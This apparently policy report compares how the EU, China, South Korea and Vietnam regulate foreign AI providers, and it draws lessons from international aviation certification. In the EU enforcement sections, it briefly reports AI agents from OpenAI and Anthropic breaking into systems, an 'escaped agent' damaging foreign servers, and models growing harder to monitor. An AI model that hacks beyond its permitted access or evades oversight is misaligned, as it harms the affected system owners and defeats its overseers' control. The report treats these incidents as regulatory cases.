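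A company that signs the Code's safety chapter sets its own limits for acceptable risk, tests the model against them and sends the AI Office a report around launch. The office does not have to approve the report. Meta refused to sign the Code when it opened for signature, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the guidelines, companies that have not signed the Code may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

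### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models, through the AI Office, since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

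The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to have the same access as the provider's own employees, including access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model. The Commission may make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach, it can issue an interim order that keeps a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. To refuse entry this way, the Commission has to find out about the danger in time.

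Suppose a company in Country A offers a frontier model in the EU and has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The AI Office suspects that the company skipped some of the cyberattack tests it reported running. The office asks for the test records, receives only summaries, and orders the company to provide access to the model by a set date. The office's evaluators find that the model helps with attacks when it was supposed to refuse. The two sides may then hold a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding.

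If that fails, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a turnover of €20 billion means a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court.

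Article 101 caps fines for model developers at 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of 15 per cent of its turnover. For small firms that break the rules for high-risk systems, the cap is the lower of the two figures, but Article 101 has no such relief for small model developers.

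The EU's rules are harder to enforce against providers abroad. A company with no assets in the Union might not pay a fine. The Commission could then threaten to restrict the model, but a restriction would have little effect if people had already downloaded the weights. A provider's home government could also obstruct enforcement. Under an order like the American one of June 2026, a company might need a licence from its own government before it could let a Commission evaluator use the model.

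Supervision of the finished system depends on who built it. If one foreign company made both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office alone supervises the company, with exceptions that include regulated products. National authorities would supervise a diagnostic chatbot, for example, because it is a medical device. If a Portuguese firm built the chatbot on a foreign model, the Portuguese authorities supervise the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model. A Portuguese authority that suspects a problem with a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. When the AI Office supervises a system, it can inspect business premises only in the EU, where a foreign chatbot company may have none.

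### The first four months of enforcement

Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies about their models' break-ins before its powers began. The Commission sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a change from a "very cooperative" approach to one in which the office expected providers to have their documents, their representative and their position on the Code ready. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm sells representative services, so he has seen the process up close but also has an interest in companies taking it seriously.

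The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the procedure that the July amendment created for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a false answer. Article 101, which governs models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and The Next Web reports that a company can be fined just for refusing one.

The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers got no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Skipping those providers makes sense as a way to save effort, but outsiders cannot tell which companies the Commission has formally questioned and which it has only talked to.

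The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents became public in October. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In November it asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions: how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

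Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into both companies that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson answered that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is a better legal theory than treating an escaped agent as a product on the market, at least if the model was already on sale in Europe, because Article 55 then applies directly to its provider. If the company never released the model, the research exclusion is still an obstacle.

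### The dispute over self-declaration

In November, several organisations, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, wrote to the EU's heads of government about enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell supported the letter. Uuk reports that the organisations argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, for example about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

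Under EU law, the provider decides whether its system is high-risk and usually assesses the system itself. It also counts the computing operations used to train its model and sets the risk limits it tests against. A provider that undercounts those operations might never notify the Commission. These judgments are harder to check when the provider is foreign, because its engineers, records and machines are mostly outside the Union.

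The Commission replies that it does not have to take declarations on trust. It can demand records, fine a company for supplying false ones, and test a model with the same access an employee has. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, a complaint tool for the public and a channel for firms that build on other companies' models. Sixty independent experts advise it. The October requests support this defence, because the AI Office reviewed what the companies had volunteered and asked for more. But the companies' responses to such requests are still their own account of events. An evaluation would be a stronger check, and by early December the Commission had not announced one.

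The critics and the Commission therefore disagree less about the law than about whether the AI Office has enough staff to use it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff. Days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. If these are in addition to the 36, the total is 74. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, though the recommendation comes from Pour Demain, which also signed the open letter. The July amendment entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the ordinary budget procedure, but gives no number.

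## Requiring a filing or a local representative: China, South Korea and Vietnam

The EU lets most foreign providers launch first and reviews their documentation afterwards, if at all. China's regulator reviews public chatbots before release. South Korea and Vietnam mainly require foreign companies to have a local representative who is answerable for them, though Vietnam also requires proof of conformity for the riskiest systems.

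### Who files in China, and with whom

China's 2023 measures cover generative AI services for the public, but only some providers have to file. The Library of Congress' *China*, a note on the final text, says Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". An earlier draft would have required every public service to go through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The final wording is narrower, but a company whose chatbot talks to thousands of strangers about any subject can hardly argue that it has no bearing on public opinion.

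Under the measures, anyone who offers the service through a programming interface is also a provider. This includes a foreign developer that sells such access to a Chinese app maker.

Chinese law has two procedures called filing that people often confuse. The algorithm filing comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The provider must submit a form with its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days after the service starts. The generative AI filing grew out of the security assessment in Article 17, and the provider must complete it before launch. A "registered model" in China is one that has completed the generative AI filing.

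The provider submits its file to the CAC's office in its province. The file contains the safety assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The provincial office checks the papers, tries out the service and passes the file to the central CAC, which reviews it again and may send it back. If the central office is satisfied, it assigns a filing number, which the provider must show to users, and adds the service to a public list. The 2023 measures set no deadline for either office to answer. A company that only connects its app to a model already on the list can use a shorter registration at the provincial office. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and has added hundreds since.

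### What the model has to pass

The test material follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced a 2024 technical document from the standards committee TC260. The standard, translated by the Georgetown University think tank CSET as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and twelve concern business misconduct and the rights of individuals. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information, so they would apply to the hospital's chatbot.

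| Material | Minimum size | Pass mark | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | None | Weekly |
| Test questions on the 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused, in a sample of 300 | Monthly |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | At most 5% refused, in a sample of 300 | Monthly |
| Training data | 4,000 items checked by hand and a tenth of the data by software, for each type of data | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software | None set |

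To pass, the model may answer no more than 15 of 300 sampled forbidden questions and refuse no more than 15 of 300 sampled permitted ones. These limits come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, and match those in the 2024 document.

The second refusal test is more surprising, because the questions the model must answer include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes. A model that declined all such questions, as a cautious foreign developer might want, would fail the standard, and so would one whose answers harmed the national image. The provider therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers. A filter alone probably won't be enough, since the 90 per cent mark appears to apply to the model's output before any later processing. The standard also requires a provider that uses foreign training data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic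 data, but does not set a ratio.

So a foreign developer that wanted to file its own model would in effect have to make a Chinese version of it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft the standard, but no foreign organisation did.

The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory, but it supports the filing, and a provider that ignores it will struggle to get a filing number. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The rule on updates gives some reason for that doubt. After an important update, the standard requires only a new in-house assessment, so the model the CAC examined may be several versions older than the one in use.

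### Blocking services from abroad

The filing requirement only constrains companies that want to operate in China. Article 20 of the 2023 measures, which was not in the April 2023 draft, covers the rest. If a service from outside the mainland, including from Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan, breaks Chinese law or the measures, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies, which must take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it. In practice, network operators block the service and app stores remove it.

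Article 20 imposes no duty on foreign providers, sets no fine, doesn't require a local representative, and offers no way to apply for admission from abroad. A foreign company can file like any other, but the filing starts at the office in the provider's own province, so in practice a company without a Chinese subsidiary or partner has nowhere to file. The leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Article 20 has little effect on them.

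The article also cannot stop a downloaded model. A Chinese firm that builds a public chatbot on foreign open weights becomes the provider and must file the service itself. The 2024 technical document required companies building on another company's foundation model to use one that the authorities had registered, which excluded unregistered foreign models. The requirements in the 2025 standard do not repeat that rule. This omission is weak evidence that such models are now accepted, because the companies that have since completed the process still use Chinese models wherever the supplier is known.

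### How Apple got in

Apple wanted to bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for writing, images and search, to iPhones in China. According to AppleWorld.Today, a senior CAC official told foreign device makers that approval would be "simple and straightforward" if they used a Chinese model that the authorities had already approved. Regulators warned that the process would be long and difficult without a local partner.

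Apple chose Alibaba, and early in 2025 the two companies submitted several jointly developed products for approval. In June, iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the applications were stuck at the CAC because of the trade dispute with the United States. If so, the delay had little to do with keywords or refusal rates, because Alibaba's Qwen models had been on the public list since 2023.

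In March 2026, Apple Intelligence features appeared on Chinese iPhones overnight, apparently by mistake, and then disappeared. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* quotes a Shanghai lawyer, You Yunting, who thought the slip exposed Apple to administrative penalties. Under the filing rule, the CAC could punish an early launch but had to rely on Apple to prevent one.

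The CAC published the registration on 15 July 2026, about a year and a half after the application. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the first clearance of AI made specifically for smartphones. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) lists the seven companies as Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Vivo, Oppo, Xiaomi and ZTE. The CAC gave no launch date.

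So foreign companies can get a service registered, but the July list gives no sign that the CAC has ever registered a foreign-built model. Tolomia's *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (2026) reports Alibaba's confirmation that Qwen will power Apple's features for Chinese users. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that Baidu will supply a second model. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that several Samsung flagship phones will carry a small model from the Chinese developer ModelBest, but it is unclear whether Samsung's registered service uses that model.

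Apple had to make its own filing even though it used a registered Chinese model, and its duties continue after the filing. Under the national standard, a company that runs a model on the phone must activate the service through official channels, check the model's output against a keyword library, update the keywords whenever the phone is online, and keep safety logs that the phone can upload or someone can export. This is a considerable concession for Apple, which sells its devices partly on the promise that personal data stays on them.

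The CAC also acts after launch. According to Merits & Tree's digest, the first phase of the CAC's 2026 campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and over six million pieces of illegal information. Many products evidently reach the Chinese market in breach of some rule, with or without a filing.

### South Korea: a representative for large foreign companies

South Korea's AI framework act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, whether or not the provider offered the system there. This test is broader than the EU's and would make it easier to deal with an agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory and damages a Korean server.

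The act has no general filing before launch. Its main rule for foreign providers is Article 36, under which an AI company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative in writing and report the appointment to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duty applies only to companies above a certain size. The enforcement decree sets three thresholds, and meeting any one of them is enough:

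- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) from AI services;
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the year.

The representative's tasks are narrower than in the EU. It submits the provider's safety documents for the most powerful models, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", and helps carry out the duties that apply to such systems. If the representative breaks the act while doing this, the law treats the breach as the foreign company's own, whereas EU authorities can fine the representative itself. The Korean rule seems better because it puts the pressure on the foreign company, which has the money and controls the model.

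Companies face little pressure to comply, however. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, about $20,000. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, this is 0.003 per cent of annual revenue. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The more important part for developers is a safety duty on models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Schwab and colleagues point out that neither the act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean reporting rule they found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, although the ministry was consulting over the summer on a notice that may fill part of the gap.

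### Vietnam: a contact point, and sometimes a certificate

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. A provider classifies its own system as high, medium or low risk before launch, and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology if the rating is medium or high. A high-risk system is, broadly, one that could seriously harm people's life, health or rights, or national security. It needs a conformity assessment before use and another after any significant change.

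The law leaves it to the Prime Minister to list the high-risk systems that an officially recognised body must certify. For other high-risk systems, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire such a body.

Vietnam requires every foreign provider of a high-risk system to have a lawful contact point in the country. If the system needs certification, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. South Korea's requirement depends on the size of the company rather than the risk of the system. A two-person start-up with a diagnostic tool could therefore need a representative in Vietnam but not in South Korea, while a very large company with a harmless translation app would need one only in South Korea.

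Vietnam's approach makes more sense if the purpose is to protect patients. Korea's is easier to administer, because an official can look up a company's revenue. In Vietnam, a provider can try to avoid the duties by classifying its system as medium-risk. Systems already in use when the Vietnamese law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

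Suppose a small foreign company with sales of $5 million a year wants to offer hospitals in all three countries a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms. In China it needs a local partner and a model that can pass the political questions, and the process may be slow. In South Korea it is below all three thresholds for appointing a representative and can start without one, though Korean medical and privacy law still applies. In Vietnam it must classify the chatbot (probably as high-risk), notify the ministry, complete an assessment and name a contact point. If the chatbot is on the certification list, the company also needs a representative and a certificate from a recognised body.

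### How common such rules are

Two studies from the second half of 2026 compare many countries. Neither counts filing rules or local representatives directly, so both give only indirect evidence.

Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and extracted every provision on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious incident reporting. They searched until 30 July 2026, used AI to help with the extraction, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, of which only 22 per cent (about 84) were in binding law.

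Requirements for evaluation are even weaker, with only six of 136 provisions binding and 90 allowing the company or body concerned to assess itself. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it, but a later chapter counts Article 30 of South Korea's act as such a duty. The abstract is probably right, because Article 30 only requires companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI certified in advance. The researchers had no fluent reader of Korean and relied on AI-assisted translation with expert checks, which may explain the error.

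Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would make assessments mandatory for providers, and those in Kenya and Nigeria would also have a regulator accredit AI auditors. None has passed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form. Switzerland has almost no binding duties of its own, which the expert who reviewed its entry attributed to reliance on the EU act's reach beyond the Union.

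The study covers a deliberately chosen set of countries that leaves out China, the United States and Vietnam, so its percentages do not describe the world. It records what the texts require, not whether anybody complies. Most importantly for foreign providers, none of its four subjects covers a duty to name a representative or register before launch. The 22 per cent shows how rarely these countries legislate on dangerous models, but it could miss a country with a strict rule on local representatives.

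*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, uses public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions in its assessment of 24 countries, including China, the United States, South Korea and Vietnam. The questions include whether a country requires approval, a licence or a filing before deployment, whether its market-access rules or compliance reviews cover cross-border AI services, and whether a court or authority has ruled on a foreign AI provider since 2024.

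The report combines the answers to individual questions into 22 indicators, without publishing the answers themselves, and gives each country a grade from S down to D. S and A mean "relatively stable arrangements". About a fifth of the countries, which would be five, reach that level on deployment controls. Fewer than 30 per cent, so at most seven, reach it on cross-border recognition, disputes and enforcement.

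These figures understate how many countries have rules on paper. A country earns an A on cross-border enforcement only if it has a market-access or dispute procedure, has issued a decision on a foreign provider, and has worked with another country on an AI investigation, enforcement or information sharing. A country with only a market-access rule for foreign AI gets a C. A country earns an A on deployment controls only if an authority has suspended or restricted a system since 2024. Requiring action is sensible because many rules are not enforced, but a country whose foreign providers all behaved well would score badly.

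The assessment has other weaknesses. The researchers looked only at public information up to 31 August 2026, and a "no" means that they found no evidence. They counted only rules that mention AI. The general privacy powers that South Korea's regulator used against DeepSeek in 2025 would therefore not count, although a decision on a specific AI product might. They credit EU law to each of France, Germany and Italy, so three strong performers share one statute. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the report, which assesses China among other countries. The report gives each country's grades on the 22 indicators, including China's, but no overall ranking. It doesn't include the answers to individual questions, so readers cannot see how the researchers judged China's filing system.

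### What a filing gains and what it costs

With a filing requirement, the authorities learn about a system before the first patient uses it. Under duties on entry, an official in Lisbon may learn of a foreign chatbot from the EU database if the provider has registered it, and otherwise from news reports. Officials can also hold up a filing, which gives a provider that wants the market a strong reason to answer questions quickly. After launch, getting answers to the same questions can take months, as it did in the Commission's exchanges with OpenAI and Anthropic.

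A hospital in Shanghai can check the public list for a chatbot's filing number, which shows that the CAC allowed the service. The list doesn't include test results, so the hospital can't use it to judge how well the chatbot answers medical questions.

China's tests also leave out much of what worries other governments about frontier models. The 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons or hacking, although a catch-all for content prohibited by law might cover some of it. A model could therefore pass comfortably and still be dangerous in ways the filing did not examine. The standard's keyword rules reflect its priorities. They require at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist core values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but set no number for violations of privacy or other personal rights.

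A country could copy the procedure without the censorship by requiring safety tests instead of political ones. Limiting the office's discretion would be harder. An office that can delay a launch indefinitely can do so for any reason, and Apple's application seems to have been held up over a trade dispute. It would help to set a deadline, for example by letting the provider launch unless the office objects with written reasons within sixty days. The office would then need enough skilled staff to review the file in time, which few countries have.

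China loses less by excluding foreign models than most countries would, because when the CAC keeps them out, Chinese users still have Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Country B has no such alternatives, and a provider facing a long and uncertain filing there may decide to stay out. Vietnam's version looks the most useful of the three for a host in that position. It requires a notification and a local contact for risky systems, and outside certification only for a short list. It depends on providers classifying their systems honestly, so the ministry would have to check a sample of those they call medium-risk.

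## How aviation accepts another country's safety certificate

A country that lacks the staff to examine a foreign system can rely on an examination that another country has already done. Civil aviation has worked this way since the 1940s. An airliner flying from Seoul to Lisbon passes over several countries whose inspectors have never seen it, and none of those countries requires a new test first.

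### The bargain in the Chicago Convention

Governments signed the treaty behind this arrangement, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, in Chicago in December 1944, and it took effect in April 1947. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, oversees it. In Article 1 of the official text (ICAO, 2000), the signatories recognise that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. A host country therefore starts with the right to keep out every foreign aircraft, and many later articles are promises about how it will use that right. These promises do not cover military, customs or police aircraft, and a separate article covers pilotless aircraft.

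Article 31 of the Chicago Convention requires every aircraft on an international flight to have a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it. This document certifies that one particular aircraft is fit to fly. Article 33 requires the other signatories to recognise the certificate if it was issued under rules at least as strict as the international minimum. *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention*, a guide by the training firm Sofema Aviation Services, explains that countries along a route therefore do not each have to certify the aircraft and its pilots again.

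ICAO sets minimum standards in annexes to the Convention, and Annex 8 covers airworthiness. A country can hold aircraft on its own register to much stricter standards, but under Article 33 it cannot turn away a foreign aircraft for meeting only the minimum.

Countries do not always meet the minimum standards. Under Article 38, a country whose rules differ from an international standard must notify ICAO, which tells the other members. An aircraft that falls short of a standard must have the shortfall noted on its certificate and needs permission from each country it enters. Notification is the weakest part of the system because it relies on governments to report their own shortcomings, and many do so late or not at all.

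The registering country can also take a certificate away. Russian airlines had registered hundreds of leased jets in Bermuda. In March 2022, after Western sanctions, Bermuda suspended their certificates because its officials could no longer check the aircraft. Russia moved many of the jets onto its own register and kept flying them.

### Approving the aircraft, the design and the airline

People who call an airliner "certified" may mean that its design, the individual aircraft or the airline has been approved. Article 33 covers only the certificate for the individual aircraft and the crew's licences, so it does not oblige a country to accept the design or the airline.

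A regulator approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The country where the manufacturer designs the aircraft does this first, and other countries usually validate its decision but may refuse or ask for more data (Lampert and Shepardson 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*, Reuters). A country needs to be satisfied with the design before it registers aircraft of that type.

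An airline gets its operating certificate from its own country, which checks its maintenance, training and management. To fly to Europe commercially, a foreign airline also needs a safety authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a similar requirement. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that about 260 of the country's 860 pilots had dubious licences. Within days, EASA suspended Pakistan International Airlines' authorisation, which it restored in November 2024. EASA never questioned the design of the Boeing 777s the airline flew.

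China's C919, a single-aisle jet that competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737, can fly abroad with only some of these approvals. *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026), a consultancy article from November, reports that Air China flies it daily to Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. Those jets are on the Chinese register, so Mongolia can accept the Chinese certificate without approving the design. To put C919s on the Malaysian register, an airline would need Malaysia's regulator to accept the design. The parent company of Malaysia Airlines is watching the jet but would prefer Western certification first, according to *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026).

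### A new airliner in a second market

Suppose a manufacturer in Country A designs a 180-seat airliner and an airline in Country B orders ten. Country A's regulator decides which rules the design must meet. Over several years, its engineers check the calculations, watch the ground tests and fly the prototypes before issuing a type certificate.

Repeating all of this would cost Country B's regulator a lot of money for little gain, so governments use bilateral agreements to avoid it. The FAA's *Bilateral Airworthiness Agreements* (1982), a circular that reprints the 24 agreements the United States had at the time, explains how they work. Broader safety agreements, including one between the United States and the EU that took effect in 2011, have since replaced many of them, but the basic method is the same.

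A country examines the foreign regulator before making an agreement. The FAA assessed the other authority's technical competence and legal powers, the country's airworthiness law, how advanced its manufacturers were, and whether it needed an agreement at all.

Once an agreement is in force, Country B must give Country A's finding the same validity as one made by its own officials. Country A's regulator must certify that the airliner meets either Country B's rules or Country A's rules plus any requirements Country B has added. Country B may add requirements to bring the airliner up to the level of safety it requires of those built at home. In the American agreement with Australia, which took effect in 1975, these could include special conditions for "novel or unusual design features". If the two regulators disagree about what a rule means, the country that wrote it decides.

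Country B's engineers can therefore spend most of their time on what is new. If the airliner has a conventional wing and an unfamiliar type of battery, they might accept the wing based on Country A's finding, review the battery tests in detail and ask for another test. Country B then issues its own type certificate. Issuing a certificate after a limited review like this is called validation. As the ten aircraft arrive, Country B registers each one and gives it a certificate of airworthiness. When one of them later flies to Country C, which has done no review of its own, Country C recognises that certificate under Article 33.

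Either government could end the agreement on 60 days' notice for any reason, including a loss of confidence in the other's regulator. The FAA maintained that it was not delegating its duty to foreign regulators, because an American type certificate for a foreign aircraft meant that the aircraft met American standards or provided equivalent safety, and the certificate had the same legal force as one for an American design.

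These agreements suit countries that build aircraft. The FAA circular states that the United States encouraged a country to seek one only if it had an aircraft industry that wanted to export to America, and that many countries accepted American aircraft without an agreement. Most of the world's regulators are in countries that only buy aircraft. They have usually adopted the conclusion of the FAA or EASA, with little to offer in exchange and few engineers who could challenge it.

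### Checking the regulator

A safety certificate is only as reliable as the authority that issued it, so aviation has three ways of checking those authorities. One is an audit by ICAO, which since 1999 has reviewed its members' safety oversight, including their laws, their inspectors' qualifications and their procedures for licensing and airworthiness. ICAO publishes a score for each country and can announce a "significant safety concern", but it cannot ground airlines.

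Since 1992, the FAA has rated foreign regulators as Category 1 if they meet ICAO's standards and Category 2 if they do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own codes. The rating applies to the regulator, so these limits cover all of the country's airlines, regardless of their individual safety records.

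The EU publishes a list of airlines that may not fly there, first issued in 2006. The list can include a single airline or every airline that a given country oversees. In April 2022 the EU added 21 Russian airlines because they were flying foreign-owned jets without valid certificates.

ICAO, the FAA and the EU all assessed Thailand's aviation regulator against broadly the same standards, but reached different outcomes. Japan blocked new Thai flights in spring 2015 after an ICAO audit, and ICAO announced a significant safety concern about the regulator that June. The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December 2015, and a few days later the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025. The outcomes probably differed because of the bodies' purposes as much as the evidence, since the FAA rates the regulator,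 while the EU can consider whether a particular airline is safe despite its regulator.

These checks test whether a regulator has the laws, staff and procedures to do its job. None of them involves a close look at how the regulator handled a particular design. The FAA would have passed such checks comfortably in 2017, when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Who grounded the 737 MAX, and when

The MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing gave the software more power over the tail than its early safety analysis had assumed. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. EASA validated the type in March 2017, the same month the FAA approved it. The aviation lecturer John Gradek told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026)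 that Canadian authorities had essentially rubber-stamped it.

A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the second crash, countries that had relied on the American certificate acted before the United States did.

| March 2019 | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China orders its airlines to stop flying the MAX, and Indonesia follows. The FAA tells other regulators that it still considers the aircraft airworthy. |
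| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia and Britain suspend MAX flights. Other European countries follow, and in the evening EASA suspends them across its member states. The FAA finds no basis for a grounding. |
| 13 March | Canada suspends the MAX, and the United States grounds it a few hours later. |

Article 33 did not stop the host countries from grounding the aircraft. Each country controls the aircraft on its own register. Article 9 of the Convention also lets it immediately restrict flying by foreign aircraft in the interest of public safety, provided that it treats all foreign nationalities alike. The groundings applied to the aircraft type, regardless of operator.

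Other regulators had usually followed the FAA in grounding aircraft. When batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s in January 2013, the FAA grounded the type, and Europe, Japan, India and others followed within about a day. With the 737 MAX in 2019, the FAA followed the other regulators. It attributed its reversal to new satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site, which suggested that the two accidents were alike. The other regulators had acted on less evidence, and they were right. The FAA's request for data was not unreasonable in principle, but the standard of proof it required for stopping flights suited an aircraft with no recent crashes.

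EASA then insisted on approving the design changes itself rather than relying on the FAA's approval. It reviewed the flight controls as a whole, well beyond MCAS, and conducted its own test flights. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021. Their terms differed in small but practical ways. EASA expressly allowed pilots to pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stall warning, and it temporarily barred the use of autopilot on certain high-precision landings. China's regulator set its own conditions in December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX in January 2023.

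European regulators have continued to review Boeing's designs. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La certification des 737 MAX 7 et 10 par la FAA* (2026) reported in June that both agencies were getting closer to certifying two more versions of the 737 MAX.

### The C919 in Europe

China's regulator, the CAAC, issued a type certificate for the C919 in September 2022, and airlines have flown it inside China since May 2023. The EU and China have had an aviation safety agreement in force since September 2020, but the EU's regulator, EASA, has still not validated the design more than four years after the CAAC certified it. The agreement sets out a procedure for the manufacturer, state-owned Comac, to follow but no deadline for EASA to decide.

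By July 2026 EASA's pilots had nearly finished flying the C919 in China. They had tested stalls and spins and found "no major hardware risks", according to two unnamed sources in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). Flight testing belongs to the third of EASA's four steps, and the sources warned that finishing it did not mean certification was imminent. In June, *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch* (Chen, 2026) described the first heavy maintenance checks on the oldest C919s, which should provide data on how the aircraft ages. In April 2025 EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, estimated that certification would take another three to six years, which puts it between 2028 and 2031. Wu still called Western validation a multi-year process in late November 2026.

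EASA validated the American-designed MAX in the same month that the FAA certified it, but has spent years reviewing the Chinese C919. European engineers have decades of experience with the FAA's work, while the C919 is the first large modern airliner that the CAAC has certified for export, so EASA ought to review it more deeply. The delay also protects Airbus, which would lose some sales to a cheaper rival. Nobody has shown that this affects EASA's work, and the reported flight-test results, which are favourable to Comac, are some evidence that it doesn't. But outsiders cannot easily tell caution from protectionism, because either could lead EASA to ask a long list of questions.

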